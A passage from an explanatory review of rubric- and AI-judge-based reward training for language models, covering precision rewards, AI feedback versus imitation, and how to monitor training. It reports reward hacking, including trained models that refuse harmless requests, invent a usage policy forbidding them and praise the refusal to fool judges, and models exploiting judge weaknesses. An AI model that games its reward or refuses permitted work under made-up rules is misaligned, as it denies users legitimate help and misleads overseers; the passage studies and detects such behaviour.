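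The relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept nearly all of the gain in precision, with precision 23.1 points above the original model's. The paper's main model uses this version, so its reward has two active terms instead of three. Adding the detail term back at a low weight was a reasonable compromise, but at a higher weight the win rate dropped below 50% again.

However, as with FactGRPO, a bonus of at most 0.1 is not always enough to offset the score gained from filler. If a model replies only that Wildes was an immigration attorney, and the judge prefers this to the reference answer, the reply scores 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60. A reply with 29 true claims, nearly all about immigration law, scores 29/30, or 0.97, even if the judge rejects it. Relevance therefore matters mainly between answers with similar precision. A stricter reward could give no credit for irrelevant claims, but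 the judge would then have to identify them reliably.

Some of the 23.1 points came before reinforcement learning, when the team trained the model to imitate the most accurate of ten sampled answers to each question. This raised precision to 55.9%. Direct preference optimisation then reached 67.8%, almost as high as the main model, but its win rate was only 37.8%. The team selected its preference pairs for precision without checking relevance, so the comparison doesn't show that the training algorithm caused the low win rate.

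VeriScore produced both the training reward and the final precision scores, although it ran on a different model for each. A trained model that had learned to exploit VeriScore's weaknesses could therefore appear more factual than it is. A different judge measured the win rate, which makes the finding about relevance more convincing, but no humans checked the answers.

### How much of the gain comes from a stronger model

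When a model improves after training on AI feedback, another approach might still have worked better. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) examined a training method common at the time, in which developers first trained a model to imitate answers by GPT-3.5 and then trained it on preferences from the much stronger GPT-4.

The second step often raised the model's win rate by more than ten points. But when the team skipped it and only trained the model to imitate GPT-4's answers, the result was as good or better. Adding GPT-4's feedback after this imitation training brought little or no further improvement. Most of the apparent gain from feedback came from using a stronger model in the second step than in the first.

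One explanation is that a judge can only choose among the answers it sees. If a weak model writes two poor answers, even a perfect preference label won't show the model what a good answer looks like, whereas a stronger model's answer will. The team included a GPT-3.5 answer in each pair to help with this, but that answer was also weaker than GPT-4's.

The finding doesn't always hold. In the checklist experiments, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate the judge's own answers lowered its Arena-Hard score from 51.3 to 32.6, while training on the judge's checklist feedback raised it to 54.6. The model had already been trained to follow instructions, so it may have had less to gain from imitation. Imitation also can't help a developer whose model is already better than any available teacher. When a stronger model is available, it makes sense to try imitation first and then measure how much feedback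 adds.

### What to monitor during training

Answer length is the easiest warning sign to check, because code can measure it on every answer. Both increases and decreases matter. Mahmoud and colleagues' models wrote much longer answers to satisfy more criteria, while a reward for precision can favour short answers with few claims. For factual tasks, the developer should also track the number of claims and the share of answers that make no claims.

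Relevance needs a separate check that doesn't use the training rubric. A judge can compare the trained model's answers with the original model's, as in Chen and colleagues' win rate. For format training, removing the constraints from the prompt, as Pyatkin and colleagues do, shows whether the model still answers the underlying question. These checks should use prompts that aren't in the training set.

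A second judge not used in training can show when the reward becomes unreliable. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the model's answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. Both scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%.

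If a second judge's scores fall while the training judge's scores rise, that is a warning sign. A constant gap between them isn't, because a stricter judge will give lower scores from the start. When the scores move in opposite directions, the developer can return to the checkpoint that the second judge scored highest and fix the reward before continuing. Claude cost 20 times as much per token, which is affordable for occasional tests but not for scoring every training answer.

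Yang and colleagues also reduced the problem by ignoring a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so that the same shortcut wasn't rewarded every time. Late in training, ignoring about half the criteria raised Claude's average score from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. The scores still fell from their peaks, so this slows reward hacking but doesn't prevent it.

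Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. They show the model the rubric, collect the answers it writes, and measure how likely the same model would be to write them without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The signal could help a developer decide when to run a fuller check.

A second judge can be fooled too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with judges that had learned from a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, which they also used to check the results. The scores GPT-OSS-120B gave eventually fell when the judges didn't reason, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment, but stayed high when they did, so the training appeared to have worked.

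But some of the trained models had learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a usage policy that forbade them, and then praise the refusal as appropriate. This fooled GPT-OSS-120B and also GPT-4.1, which had no role in training. One model that did this won about 90% of its comparisons on a public test of creative writing, though anyone who read a few of its answers would have seen the problem.

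People should therefore keep reading fresh samples throughout training. Random answers show how the model behaves overall, but it helps to add some that the training judge accepted, because overrated answers are more common among them. In the example at the start of this section, after five rounds the average reward has risen by only 0.01, while bluffs make up 1.8% of all answers and 4.9% of accepted ones. A sample of 100 random answers then has an 84% chance of including at least one bluff, compared with 99% for a sample of 100 accepted answers.

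A developer can also try all this out before a large run. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a judge known biases so they can tell when a model starts to exploit them. If the planned checks miss a bias the developer planted, they are unlikely to catch an unknown one.
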